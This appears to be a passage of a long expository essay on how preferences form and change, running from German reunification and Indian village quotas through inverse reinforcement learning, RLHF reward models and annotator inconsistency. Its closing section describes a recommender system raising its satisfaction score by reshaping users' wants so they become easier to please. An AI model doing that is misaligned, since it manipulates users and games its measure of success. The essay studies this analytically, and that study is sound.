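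*The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) warns against treating the division as a natural experiment. The regions that became East and West Germany already differed socially and economically before the war. The war and the occupying armies affected the two sides differently, and about a fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who disliked a strong state were the most likely to leave, the people who stayed would favour one even if communism had changed nobody's mind. Selective migration could also explain part of the age pattern, since most of those who left were from the older generations. It can't easily explain why East Germans interviewed in both 1997 and 2002 moved closer to West German views. So communism probably shaped what people wanted, but nobody knows exactly how much.

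### Villages that had to elect women

Village councils in the Indian state of West Bengal provide a cleaner test, because the law there assigned a rule more or less at random. Since 1998 it has reserved a third of council leaderships for women at each election, by taking every third council on a numbered list. Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009), in *Powerful Women*, looked at what happened in 2008 in contests that were open to both sexes:

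| | Leadership never reserved before | Leadership reserved in 1998 and 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Women among council leaders | 11% | 18.5% |
| Women among candidates for ordinary seats | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Women among winners of ordinary seats | 4.9% | 10.7% |

The first row covers six districts and the other rows cover one. The rise in candidates is statistically clearer than the rise in winners. One earlier term with a reserved leadership position made little difference, so the effect seems to require two terms.

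To find out why, the researchers played villagers a recording of a leader's speech, read by a man for half of them and by a woman for the rest. They also described a leader's decision, varying only the leader's sex. Men judged female leaders less effective, but only in villages where the leadership had never been reserved for women.

But villagers of both sexes still said they preferred male leaders. The quota did not weaken that preference, and may have strengthened it among men. It mainly changed men's beliefs about how well women lead, and their earlier beliefs seem to have been wrong. Men gave the first women to hold reserved leaderships poor ratings, although these women's villages had built or repaired more public works, of similar quality, and villagers there were less likely to have paid bribes.

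A defender of the quota can therefore say that the quota corrected a mistake, much as a council might correct a resident who wrongly thinks the site floods. Better political networks and the example of other women may also have helped female candidates. The German case is harder to judge, because East Germans may have learned that state provision works or may simply have got used to it. Elster's test for the farm labourer was to send him back and see whether his preference lasted, but reunification moved people in only one direction.

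### Agreeing to a rule that will change you

Brennan and Buchanan's farmer can't foresee how a general rule about prices will affect him, but he knows he will want a higher income. If a rule will also change what he wants, he has to decide now about a life he will later judge differently.

Suppose a country chooses between generous public pensions and private saving, and that after twenty years of either system 70 per cent of voters would choose to keep it. A referendum held then would approve whichever system the country had. Holding the referendum at the start would avoid this circularity, but earlier rules would already have shaped what voters wanted, as they do in every country.

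The economist Viktor Vanberg, who built on Buchanan's work, thinks individuals can still be the basis of a rule that changes their preferences. He distinguishes two ways of justifying a rule. Under utility individualism, the justification is how well the rule satisfies people, so an economist has to measure each person's utility and work out the total. Under choice individualism, it is only people's voluntary and informed agreement. Changing wants are a serious problem for the first approach, because the rule alters the wants used to evaluate it. They matter less for the second, because people can only choose by the wants they have at the time. An expert may warn the pension voters that their views will probably change, but may not decide for them.

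Other economists reply that information doesn't make a choice a person's own. Almost all the seriously ill patients kept their answers even after learning that the defaults on their forms had been assigned at random. Information also has to come in some order and wording. A woman may know exactly what the law allows her but never have had the chance to question what her family taught her to want. These critics would expand Vanberg's conditions to include education, varied media and time to reflect.

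Vanberg could rightly answer that nobody else had a better claim to decide for the patients, but that only settles who should decide. If voters would have accepted the other pension system just as readily after living with it, their agreement gives the government authority to run the present one but doesn't show that it is better.

The economist von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co‐evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, gives a practical reason for not looking too closely at where preferences come from. In a secret ballot, every vote counts whatever caused it, and no election would produce a result if officials had to approve the causes first. He thinks society should treat purchases the same way until a problem appears. If many people regret what they bought from door-to-door salesmen, for instance, the legislature can look into how the salesmen work and give buyers a right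 to return the goods. Society would therefore examine the causes of preferences only in response to specific complaints, and anyone who wants to intervene would have to make the case for it.

He adds that the influences on people must compete. Under this condition, the wants of East Germans in 1980 would have carried little weight, since the state controlled the schools, the press and television. The condition is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to say which wants are good. But competition may not be enough. Before 1998, women in West Bengal were legally free to stand for election and parties were free to nominate them, but voters who had never seen a woman lead had little reason to take the risk. They learned what they had been missing only after a rule limited their choice to women.

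### More options, whatever you come to want

Sugden argues that rules should give people opportunities rather than try to satisfy their preferences. A menu that contains everything on another menu, plus something else, offers more opportunity. Someone with the larger menu can still have whatever she would have taken from the smaller one, even if she changes her mind. A government can therefore defend a rule that enlarges people's menus without predicting what the rule will make them want.

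Sugden's "responsible person" regards all her choices as her own, including past ones she wouldn't make today and future ones she can't foresee, and sees no need for a guardian to protect her from herself. Sugden showed that competitive markets do well by this standard even when preferences are incoherent, because anyone willing to pay what a thing costs can get it.

The criterion is much less useful for a town council. A menu that contains only a park is neither larger nor smaller than one that contains only a market, so the council can't decide what to build by comparing menus. Von Weizsäcker, who cites Sugden's result about markets, doubts that anybody will find a similar result for politics. The criterion is also awkward to apply to the village quotas, because whether they enlarged the voters' menu depends on how many elections we count. Voters had fewer people to choose from at a reserved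 election, but after two such elections more women stood for open seats.

Christian Schubert, another economist, objects that the responsible person is a poor model for the rest of us. People who are unsure what they will want don't always try to keep every option open. A smoker may prefer a house without cigarettes, and someone may care which tastes she develops as well as whether she can satisfy them.

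Sugden doubts that people want protection from their own later choices as often as reformers suppose. It also helps his case that a smoker can throw away her cigarettes but can't easily reverse a government ban on them. This is a good reason to leave people more options when they can remove the unwanted ones themselves, but sometimes they can't. A recovering gambler can stay out of one casino, but she can't control how many open in her town.

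### Improvement without circles

Von Weizsäcker still wants to judge changes by people's preferences, even though the changes alter those preferences. He worries that a society might make a series of changes, each an improvement according to its preferences at the time, and end up back where it began. In the Grimms' tale of Hans in Luck, Hans starts with a lump of gold and makes one trade after another, pleased with each, until he has nothing. If somebody then offered him a lump of gold, he would presumably take it and could start again.

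Suppose a town can turn its square into a park or a market, and residents' wants change with whatever is there.

| How wants change | While the square is a park | While it is a market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against whatever is in place | They prefer a market | They prefer a park | The town keeps switching |
| In favour of whatever is in place | They prefer a park | They prefer a market | The town keeps what it has |

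In the top row, residents always want the use they don't have. Each switch looks like progress, but after two switches the square is back to its original use and the town has paid for building work twice. In the bottom row, residents endorse whichever use they live with, so no cycle can start.

Von Weizsäcker calls preferences "adaptive" if they change in the second way. Since Elster uses the word differently, it is clearer to call this status-quo-favouring preference change. The exact condition concerns any two options *x* and *y*:

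- if a person who has *x* prefers *y*, she still prefers *y* to *x* once she has got used to *y*;
- if she is indifferent between them while she has *x*, she finds *y* at least as good as *x* once she has got used to *y*.

Preferences that never change meet this condition trivially. The condition also allows people to want something new, as long as a shift in their tastes doesn't make them regret getting it.

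He then considers sequences of baskets of goods in which a person always prefers the next basket to the one she has, judging by the wants her current basket has given her. He proves two theorems about these improvement sequences.

1. If preferences favour the status quo in this sense, no improvement sequence ever returns to its starting point.
2. If no improvement sequence ever returns to its starting point, preferences favour the status quo in this sense.

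Both theorems assume that people prefer a basket with more of everything. They also assume continuity, which means roughly that tiny changes in the baskets don't reverse a preference. The first theorem also needs a regularity condition. With two goods, we can draw a curve through all the baskets that a person finds as good as her present one. If her wants change, the curve through her present basket may change, but the old and new curves must not cross anywhere else.

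The proof of the second theorem is short in the simplest case. Suppose the condition fails because Ruth prefers *y* while she has *x*, but finds *x* at least as good once she has *y*. Let *x*⁺ be *x* plus a little of every good. If the addition is small enough, she will still swap *x*⁺ for *y*. But once she is used to *y*, she prefers *x*⁺, because it is better than *x*, which she finds at least as good as *y*. So she swaps back to *x*⁺, where she started.

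Von Weizsäcker believes that the theory extends beyond baskets of goods, but for a short list of separate projects the first theorem can fail. Suppose a resident's ranking depends on what stands on the empty site:

| What stands there | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Housing | Park | Market |
| Housing | Market | Housing | Park |
| Market | Park | Market | Housing |

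When she lives beside the park, she wants housing, and once it is built, she is still glad that it replaced the park. She then wants a market, and later a park again, and she approves of each change afterwards too. Her preferences meet the status-quo-favouring condition for every pair, yet she ends up back at the park. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it deals with goods whose amounts vary continuously, and there is nothing halfway between a park and a market.

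Where the theorem does apply, it allows progress that people would have rejected at the start. A resident might prefer a small garden to an untidy empty site, but prefer the empty site to a large park. After a few years with the garden, she might want to extend it into a park, and then never want to go back. In that case she has approved of every step that led to the park, and von Weizsäcker says that she prefers it indirectly. He argues that a society can keep reforming itself only if people don't regularly regret the reforms they asked for, and that preferences of this kind make such regret less likely.

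He considers them realistic because people form habits, know their present situation best and find it hard to switch. The German survey partly fits this pattern, since people from each side tended to favour the arrangements they had lived under.

### The fox again

Elster's fox fits the bottom row of the table about the square, because his wants also shift in favour of whatever he has. Elster distrusts this kind of change, but in the case of the square it prevents a series of improvements from leading back to where it started.

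A step counts as an improvement only if it is better by the preferences people had before it. The fox still wanted the grapes when the farmer shut him out, so the farmer can't call the exclusion an improvement, however content the fox became later. In this respect, the test is better than asking people afterwards whether they mind.

Unfortunately, the resigned fox wouldn't count a ladder as an improvement either, so by the same test there is no case for letting him back in. A government could impose a bad rule, wait until people got used to it, and then truthfully say that repealing it would not be progress by their present standards.

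Von Weizsäcker is more worried about stagnation than injustice. If every change needed a majority, and most people were attached to the status quo, hardly anything would change. He concludes that a democracy needs a market economy, in which a firm can sell a new product to a few willing customers without first persuading everyone else. Others may then copy those customers and come to like the product too. He may well be right about telephones, but the argument is weaker for changes that only the law can make, such as reserving a third of council leaderships in West Bengal for women.

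### Changing wants by argument

People can try to change each other's preferences instead of waiting for them to change. Elster took up this idea in "The Market and the Forum", drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A resident who speaks at a public meeting can't just say that a park would raise the value of her house. She has to give reasons that other people might accept, such as children's need for somewhere to play. Because it is uncomfortable to keep saying things she doesn't believe, she may eventually come to care about the children.

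Elster raised several doubts about this. If the town forces everyone to take part, it interferes with their freedom, but if it doesn't, the keenest people will decide for the rest. People may disagree about basic values however long they talk, and since they can't talk forever, they will have to vote in the end. He also feared that discussion could make people more selfish or less sensible. People might agree only to conform, and he said he would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it. Finally, selfish people can usually find a public-spirited argument for what they want, so the homeowner may keep talking about children when her concern is still her house.

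But discussion may be useful even if it doesn't produce agreement. Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens answer questions, read balanced material, discuss the issue in small groups and with experts, then answer the questions again. Participants did not generally agree more afterwards, but their rankings came closer to being single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked when the options can be placed along one shared line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The change was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

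Majority preferences can't form a cycle when an odd number of voters all have single-peaked rankings along the same line. The rankings of Ruth (park, housing, market), Pia (housing, market, park) and Tom (market, park, housing) do produce a cycle. If all three come to see housing as the middle option between a park and a market, Ruth's and Pia's rankings are already single-peaked, but Tom's isn't, because he puts the middle option last. If discussion leads him to put housing second, housing beats both alternatives by two votes to one, even though all three voters still have different favourites.

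However, they could have seen a different option as the middle one:

| Option they see as the middle one | Who changes their mind | Their new ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Tom | Market, housing, park | Housing |
| Park | Pia | Housing, park, market | Park |
| Market | Ruth | Park, market, housing | Market |

Discussion ends the circle in every case, but the winner is whichever option residents come to see as the compromise. If the council's opening presentation describes housing as the sensible middle way, it may settle the vote without changing anybody's favourite. A fair discussion therefore requires both accurate facts and the chance for residents to challenge how the council has framed the question. Even then, two equally fair discussions might end differently.

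### What people are able to do

Sen and Nussbaum would rather start from capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, moving about freely and taking part in public life. Sen points out that someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. A government that looks only at what people eat, or at whether they complain, may miss this difference.

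This approach avoids the circularity in the fox example. The farmer took away the fox's ability to eat grapes, and the fox's later indifference does not restore it, so a rule can't pass the test by discouraging people from wanting what it takes away. The approach also supports the village quotas without waiting for men to approve of them. If the aim is for women to really be able to hold office, the villagers' continued preference for male leaders matters only as an obstacle.

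Critics can call the capability approach paternalistic, because somebody has to decide which capabilities matter and many of the people concerned may disagree. Nussbaum proposes a list of ten, including bodily health, bodily integrity, play and control over one's environment, and wants governments to secure a minimum of each. Sen declines to fix a list and leaves the choice to public reasoning. This respects people's own views more, but it depends on the kind of discussion that Elster had doubts about, and people resigned to their circumstances may not ask for much in a discussion either.

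Nussbaum mainly answers that a government should normally make sure people are able to do something and let them decide whether to do it. A woman who has a real chance to stand for the council can still stay at home. This answers the complaint that governments would tell adults how to live, but it doesn't fully answer taxpayers who would rather spend the money on something else, or people who think women should not hold office at all. Nussbaum can reply that deferring to existing preferences isn't neutral, because earlier rules helped to form them. That seems correct, but it only shows that deferring needs a defence too. She still has to persuade people that the things on her list are worth having.

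The list may not settle what to build on the site, even for those who accept it. Adequate shelter comes under bodily health, and a park gives people somewhere to play. If some residents are sleeping in doorways, the council has a strong reason to build housing, even if the majority wants something else and those residents have got used to sleeping there. If everybody has a decent home and there is another park nearby, the list doesn't favour any of the three uses, and the council has to ask residents what they want. Their answers will still be partly shaped by the town they grew up in, but those who lose the vote will have somewhere to live.

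## Can a person's values be recovered from imperfect choices?

A council could watch what residents do instead of asking them what they want. Engineers already do this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

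The method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that explains what people did. A reward function is a numerical score over outcomes or actions. For chess, a programmer can write one down: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Writing one for scrambling an egg is much harder, so the machine has to learn it from people who can cook.

What people choose depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, but an observer sees only the choice. A driver who takes the slow road may like the view, or he may not know about the fast road.

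### Three reasons for taking the bus

The best-known statement of the problem is Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is then *p(R)*. They suppose that the observer knows this behaviour perfectly and only has to work out *p* and *R*.

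Suppose Ruth can take the bus or walk to work, and always takes the bus. At least three descriptions fit:

| | Reward for the bus | Reward for walking | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the bus and is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Takes the bus |
| She dislikes the bus and always errs | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Takes the bus |
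| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Takes the bus whatever the rewards | Takes the bus |

Watching her make a thousand other choices wouldn't help, because whatever she picks, the first description can give it a high reward, the second can give it a low one, and the third can add another habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the rewards.

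A machine that only has to predict what Ruth will do can use any of the three descriptions, but the difference matters if it acts on her behalf. On the first description it should buy her a bus pass, on the second it should cancel the one she has, and on the third it can do either. A machine that has no information about the reward function runs a serious risk whatever it does. Everitt and colleagues showed that for any policy there is some reward function on which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could, and Armstrong and Mindermann use this result.

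### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this doesn't pick out the right one:

1. Any correct description of Ruth's wants and planner is enough to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
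2. A program for her behaviour becomes a full description if we add a few words, such as "and she wants nothing" or "and this is exactly what she wants".
3. These uninformative descriptions are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Any description can also be reversed by changing the sign of the rewards and making the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones. This adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't distinguish a description from its opposite.

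The argument assumes a programming language in which these changes are short to write. Someone could design a strange language in which the true description is the shortest, but they would need to know that description first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a description most people would find sensible is more complicated than the uninformative ones, because it has to include a lot of detail about people's biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what somebody will pay for wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate. Even if this conjecture is false, the fourth step still leaves the observer unable to tell whether Ruth likes or hates the bus.

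People who know Ruth can tell what she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. They infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. An observer can therefore learn what Ruth wants from her choices, but only if he first assumes something about how wants lead to behaviour.

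### Assuming that mistakes are random

The most common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the standard version, a person chooses A over B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/τ)),

where *u* is the reward and *τ* measures how noisy her choices are. If A is better by 1 unit and *τ* is 1, she chooses A 73 per cent of the time. If *τ* is 0.5, she chooses it 88 per cent of the time. Somebody who disliked the bus would then take it less than half the time, so this assumption rules out the second description of Ruth.

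However, the formula uses only the ratio of the rewards to the noise. As *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out for competitive games, doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged. A careful person with little at stake therefore looks the same as a careless person with a lot at stake. If a council assumed that everyone is equally careful and added up the rewards, it would treat the people who chose most consistently as the ones who cared most.

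Occasional mistakes can help the observer, though. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) finds that a moderator cannot learn players' utilities from their responses in the limit where the players become perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person always takes the better option, even if it is only slightly better, so her choices show how she ranks the options but not how much she prefers one to another.

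The assumption works badly when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a woman wants a pension but every month puts off applying. An observer who treats her delays as mostly sensible will become more and more certain that she doesn't want one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) sums up the research on such errors as finding that a wrong assumption about how people choose almost always leads to a wrong reward function. In some tasks where actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the assumption can produce an enormous error in the inferred rewards.

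### What choices leave open even then

Recent work also examines how much an observer could learn if his assumption about people's mistakes were correct. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that even unlimited data would leave a whole family of possible reward functions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choices depend only on the differences in value between the available actions, so raising the value of every action in a situation by the same amount does not change what people choose.

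For example, suppose Ruth values a reward at the next step at 0.9 times the same reward now. One reward function gives her nothing for going to the bus stop. Another is the same except that it adds 0.9 when she sets out for the stop and subtracts 1 at the next step, when she leaves it by bus or on foot. When she sets out, the later loss is worth 0.9 to her, so the two changes cancel and she behaves the same way under both functions.

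Suppose the council now closes the stop, and anybody who sets out for it ends up back at home. The second reward function still adds 0.9 each time Ruth sets out, but she never reaches the point where it subtracts 1. It may therefore predict that she will keep setting out for the closed stop. This is a problem for economists, who often infer rewards to predict the effects of changes nobody has tried. One study in Rawat and Rust's survey used this approach to predict the effects of a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars.

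Researchers can choose one reward function from the family by convention, but the data don't support it over the others. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has the more modest goal of finding a reward function that makes people respond in approximately the same way as the true one. This is reasonable for prediction, but less helpful if the council wants to know how much Ruth would gain from a better bus service.

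The observer also has to know what else a person could have done. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or transport that a person can't use. An observer who missed this would repeat the mistake of people who thought Vasanti stayed with her husband because she wanted to.

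### Learning the mistakes, or asking about them

Schwarzer and colleagues try to avoid assumptions about how people err. They train a system on examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. If people who wanted a red block had always reached for the blue one, the system would learn that reaching for blue means wanting red. It did almost as well as possible on an earlier test with flawed behaviour. On robotics tasks, it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very bad.

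This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by supplying the missing information, but somebody has to know the right rewards for the training examples. In a robotics task, the experimenter sets them. A council could pay residents to win points in a game and study their mistakes when they want points, but it would then have to assume that they make the same kind of mistakes about parks. Schwarzer and colleagues prove their guarantee only for behaviour that comes from the same source as the training data. People value even the same bets differently when they choose between them and when they name a price, so it would be risky to rely on the guarantee for choices about parks after training on a game.

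Psychology can help fill the gap. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses a model of attention to infer people's biases from what they do. If the driver on the slow road never noticed the sign for the fast one, his route is poor evidence that he likes the view. But such a model can't settle whether Sam made a mistake when a health leaflet led him to choose the park.

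The council could also ask people what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people's judgments about their own wants vary with things as trivial as question order, and that their judgments about rationality vary too. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to Allais's puzzle, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational.

That is a good reason not to treat people's statements as final, but it doesn't make them worthless. An observer who insists that Ruth hates the bus can dismiss her statement that she likes it as one more mistake. To reject his view, we need only the modest assumption that people usually mean what they say about such things. That assumption is enough to settle whether Ruth likes the bus, but not whether she would gain slightly more from a park than from a market.

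### How a chatbot gets its reward function

Companies face this problem when they train chatbots. Most rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe briefly. It starts with a language model that can already produce text:

1. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
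2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices.
3. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores.

The reward model usually relies on the same formula as before, with *τ* set to 1. If annotators choose A over B with probability *p*, the gap between the scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A 50–50 split gives a gap of 0, and a 90–10 split gives a gap of 2.20. The formula treats how often people choose A as a measure of how much better they think A is, but the two can be very different. Nearly everybody would take £10 over £9.99, so the formula would give a large gap for a difference of a penny.

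It also goes wrong when choices depend on context. Suppose annotators choose A 90 per cent of the time when the question has one wording, but only 20 per cent of the time when it has another wording that means the same. The developer pools the answers without recording which wording each annotator saw:

| Share of answers from the first wording | Choices of A, pooled | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 2.20 |
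| 70% | 69% | 0.80 |
| Half | 55% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 |
| None | 20% | −1.39 |

With equal numbers of answers from each wording, the gap is 0.20, which would normally mean that people slightly prefer A. But people don't have a slight preference for A under either wording. Collecting more data in the same way would only make the estimate of 0.20 more precise. If fewer than 43 per cent of the answers came from the first wording, B would get the higher score, so the developer could unknowingly decide which response wins through the mix of wordings. A language model trained only to maximise this score would always give the winning response, however small the gap.

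### Scoring the same greeting 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this kind of instability in real data. They argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have worried about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related. He concluded that these people held no view on the questions, and he called their answers non-attitudes.

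Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which the same annotator had scored similar items. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

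| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators scored | Replies | Harmfulness of prompts |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Typical annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

One annotator saw the prompt "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Those scores are hard to explain by any settled opinion about the greeting, though they may have depended on what else she had just read.

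The overall rates are less convincing because they include differences that don't look like mistakes. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies, and an annotator can sensibly score different replies differently. The rate was about 55 per cent in a check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, so it also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

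The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For instance, they thought it worse to ask what personal details a school keeps about its pupils than to ask how it records grades. In 106 cases, the annotator also rated that prompt as more harmful, by more than 15 points. The researchers counted these cases among the 240 inconsistent ones, but later classified them as consistent.

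The other three pairs are a fairer test, because the two prompts in each pair ask for much the same thing. Annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of these cases, and by more than 30 points in 17 per cent.

| What both prompts ask about | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
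| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Where or what Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

One annotator scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Individual annotators were almost as unstable about the app, but their changes mostly cancelled out, so the app's averages are nearly the same, while the reactor's average fell by 15 points. Averaging over many people removes changes that cancel out but not a overall shift in one direction, and a developer who asks each question in only one wording can't tell which kind of instability she has.

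To find out what caused the inconsistencies, the researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form when they hear the question. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion or carelessness, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

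The researchers admit that this classification rests on their own interpretation and that others might classify some cases differently. They also looked only at cases they had already found inconsistent, so we can't infer from 25 out of 44 how common non-attitudes are among annotators' answers in general.

They then asked whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on a prompt. This time they measured inconsistency by how much an annotator's scores varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with random selections of her scores. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The paper reports that when the researchers drew groups of five and took a majority vote, removing the less consistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Its appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent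 half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but doesn't show how the percentage follows from these counts.

However, the more consistent annotators may not have been better judges. Suppose one person scores five privacy prompts between 90 and 100, and another scores them 10, 20, 50, 80 and 100. If their other scores vary equally, the second person counts as less consistent, although she may have noticed that some prompts are much worse than others. Her average would also be lower, which could help explain the 13-point difference.

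Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 15- and 30-point thresholds themselves, though they report that thresholds of 10 or 20 points don't change the main results. They say it remains an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators produces a better reward model. But they estimate that checking annotators' stability by repeating 5 per cent of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project.

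### When a tie is not a tie

Even a stable 50–50 split between responses A and B can mean several things. Every annotator may think the two are equally good. Half may strongly prefer A and the other half B. Or nobody may be able to rank them, and they all pick one because the form requires an answer. A reward model gives A and B the same score in each case.

Lena couldn't rank the park against the market even when the park had a pond, which suggests that she wasn't simply indifferent. Suppose she picks at random whenever she can't rank two plans, but chooses the park with a pond over the plain park nine times out of ten. If we ask her about each pair equally often and fit one score to each plan, we get this:

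| Choice | Lena | Best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Park with a pond over plain park | 90% | 76% |
| Park with a pond over market | 50% | 64% |
| Market over plain park | 50% | 64% |

The market's score falls between those of the two parks, though Lena never ranked it there. The scores also understate how much she likes the pond. No set of scores can match her answers, because if the plain park and the market had equal scores, adding the pond would have to help the park as much against the market as against the plain park.

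A developer who examined the poor fit might notice a problem but couldn't identify its cause. Lena may be unable to compare parks with markets, or she may have thought about play in some comparisons and shops in others. Wang's objection to maximising a single score therefore also applies to reward models. Developers could give annotators a button for "I can't compare these", but some would probably press it just to avoid a difficult question.

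### Rules for the job

If preferences are so hard to recover, AI developers could aim at something else. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on making AI systems fit human values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Smart and colleagues draw on an earlier critique by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who call this approach "preferentist". In their summary, it assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI systems to preference data is a good way to make them safe.

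Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems follow norms that suit their role. A town clerk, for example, has to record objections accurately even if the mayor would prefer her to leave some out, and nobody needs to measure how much the mayor minds. A chatbot could similarly have a rule against helping anybody override a reactor's safety systems. Its developer wouldn't have to ask annotators whether one wording of such a request was worth 80 points and another 65. The system would still have to recognise both as the same request, but it would have a clear standard for treating them alike.

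Norms conflict too. A clerk should be open with the public and should also protect people's privacy, but she can't fully do both when a tenant asks to see every complaint about his landlord. People may also disagree about what the norms should be. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49 per cent mentioned it, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the system to state unpopular views. Some participants also wanted guardrails, meaning limits on what the system will say or do, while others rejected them.

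This is only indirect evidence against role norms. Participants wrote an average of about 40 words on what they wanted, and weren't trying to agree on rules for everybody. Someone who dislikes guardrails might still accept them in a chatbot that children use. Many participants also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request. That distinction is easy to write into a rule but hard to express by choosing between two responses.

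Somebody still has to decide which norms to adopt. If people vote on them, they face the council's old problems with ballots again. If the norms need only general acceptance, as Brennan and Buchanan's rules do, that acceptance may still depend on the wording. Norms also can't remove the need to find out what individuals want, because one of an assistant's main duties is to help the person using it. When Ruth asks for the best way into town, the assistant still has to work out whether she would mind walking.

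## What if the system that learns preferences also changes them?

If the assistant sends Ruth by bus every day for a year, she may grow to dislike walking more than she did at the start. Its guess that she prefers the bus will then be right, but partly because it acted on that guess.

Companies often score systems that learn preferences by user satisfaction. A system can raise its score by serving people's wants better, or by changing those wants into ones that are easier to serve. It can do the second without planning to, because training reinforces whatever raised the score, and a user who has become easier to please can raise it as much as a better recommendation does.

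### Two months of easy reading

Suppose Ruth uses an app that recommends articles. At first, she values a month of demanding articles at 10 and a month of easy ones at 4. After a month of easy articles, she values a demanding month at 3 and an easy one at 8, perhaps because she has lost the habit of concentrating. A month of demanding articles doesn't change these values from where they started.

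The app sticks to one kind of article for two months. We can score the result by Ruth's values at the start, her values in each month, or her values at the end. In the middle column of the table, we assume that half of the demanding articles turn out to be worthless, so a month of them is worth only 5.

| Ruth's values used for scoring | Demanding, all good | Demanding, half good | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
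| At the start | 10 + 10 = 20 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| In each month | 10 + 10 = 20 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| At the end | 10 + 10 = 20 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

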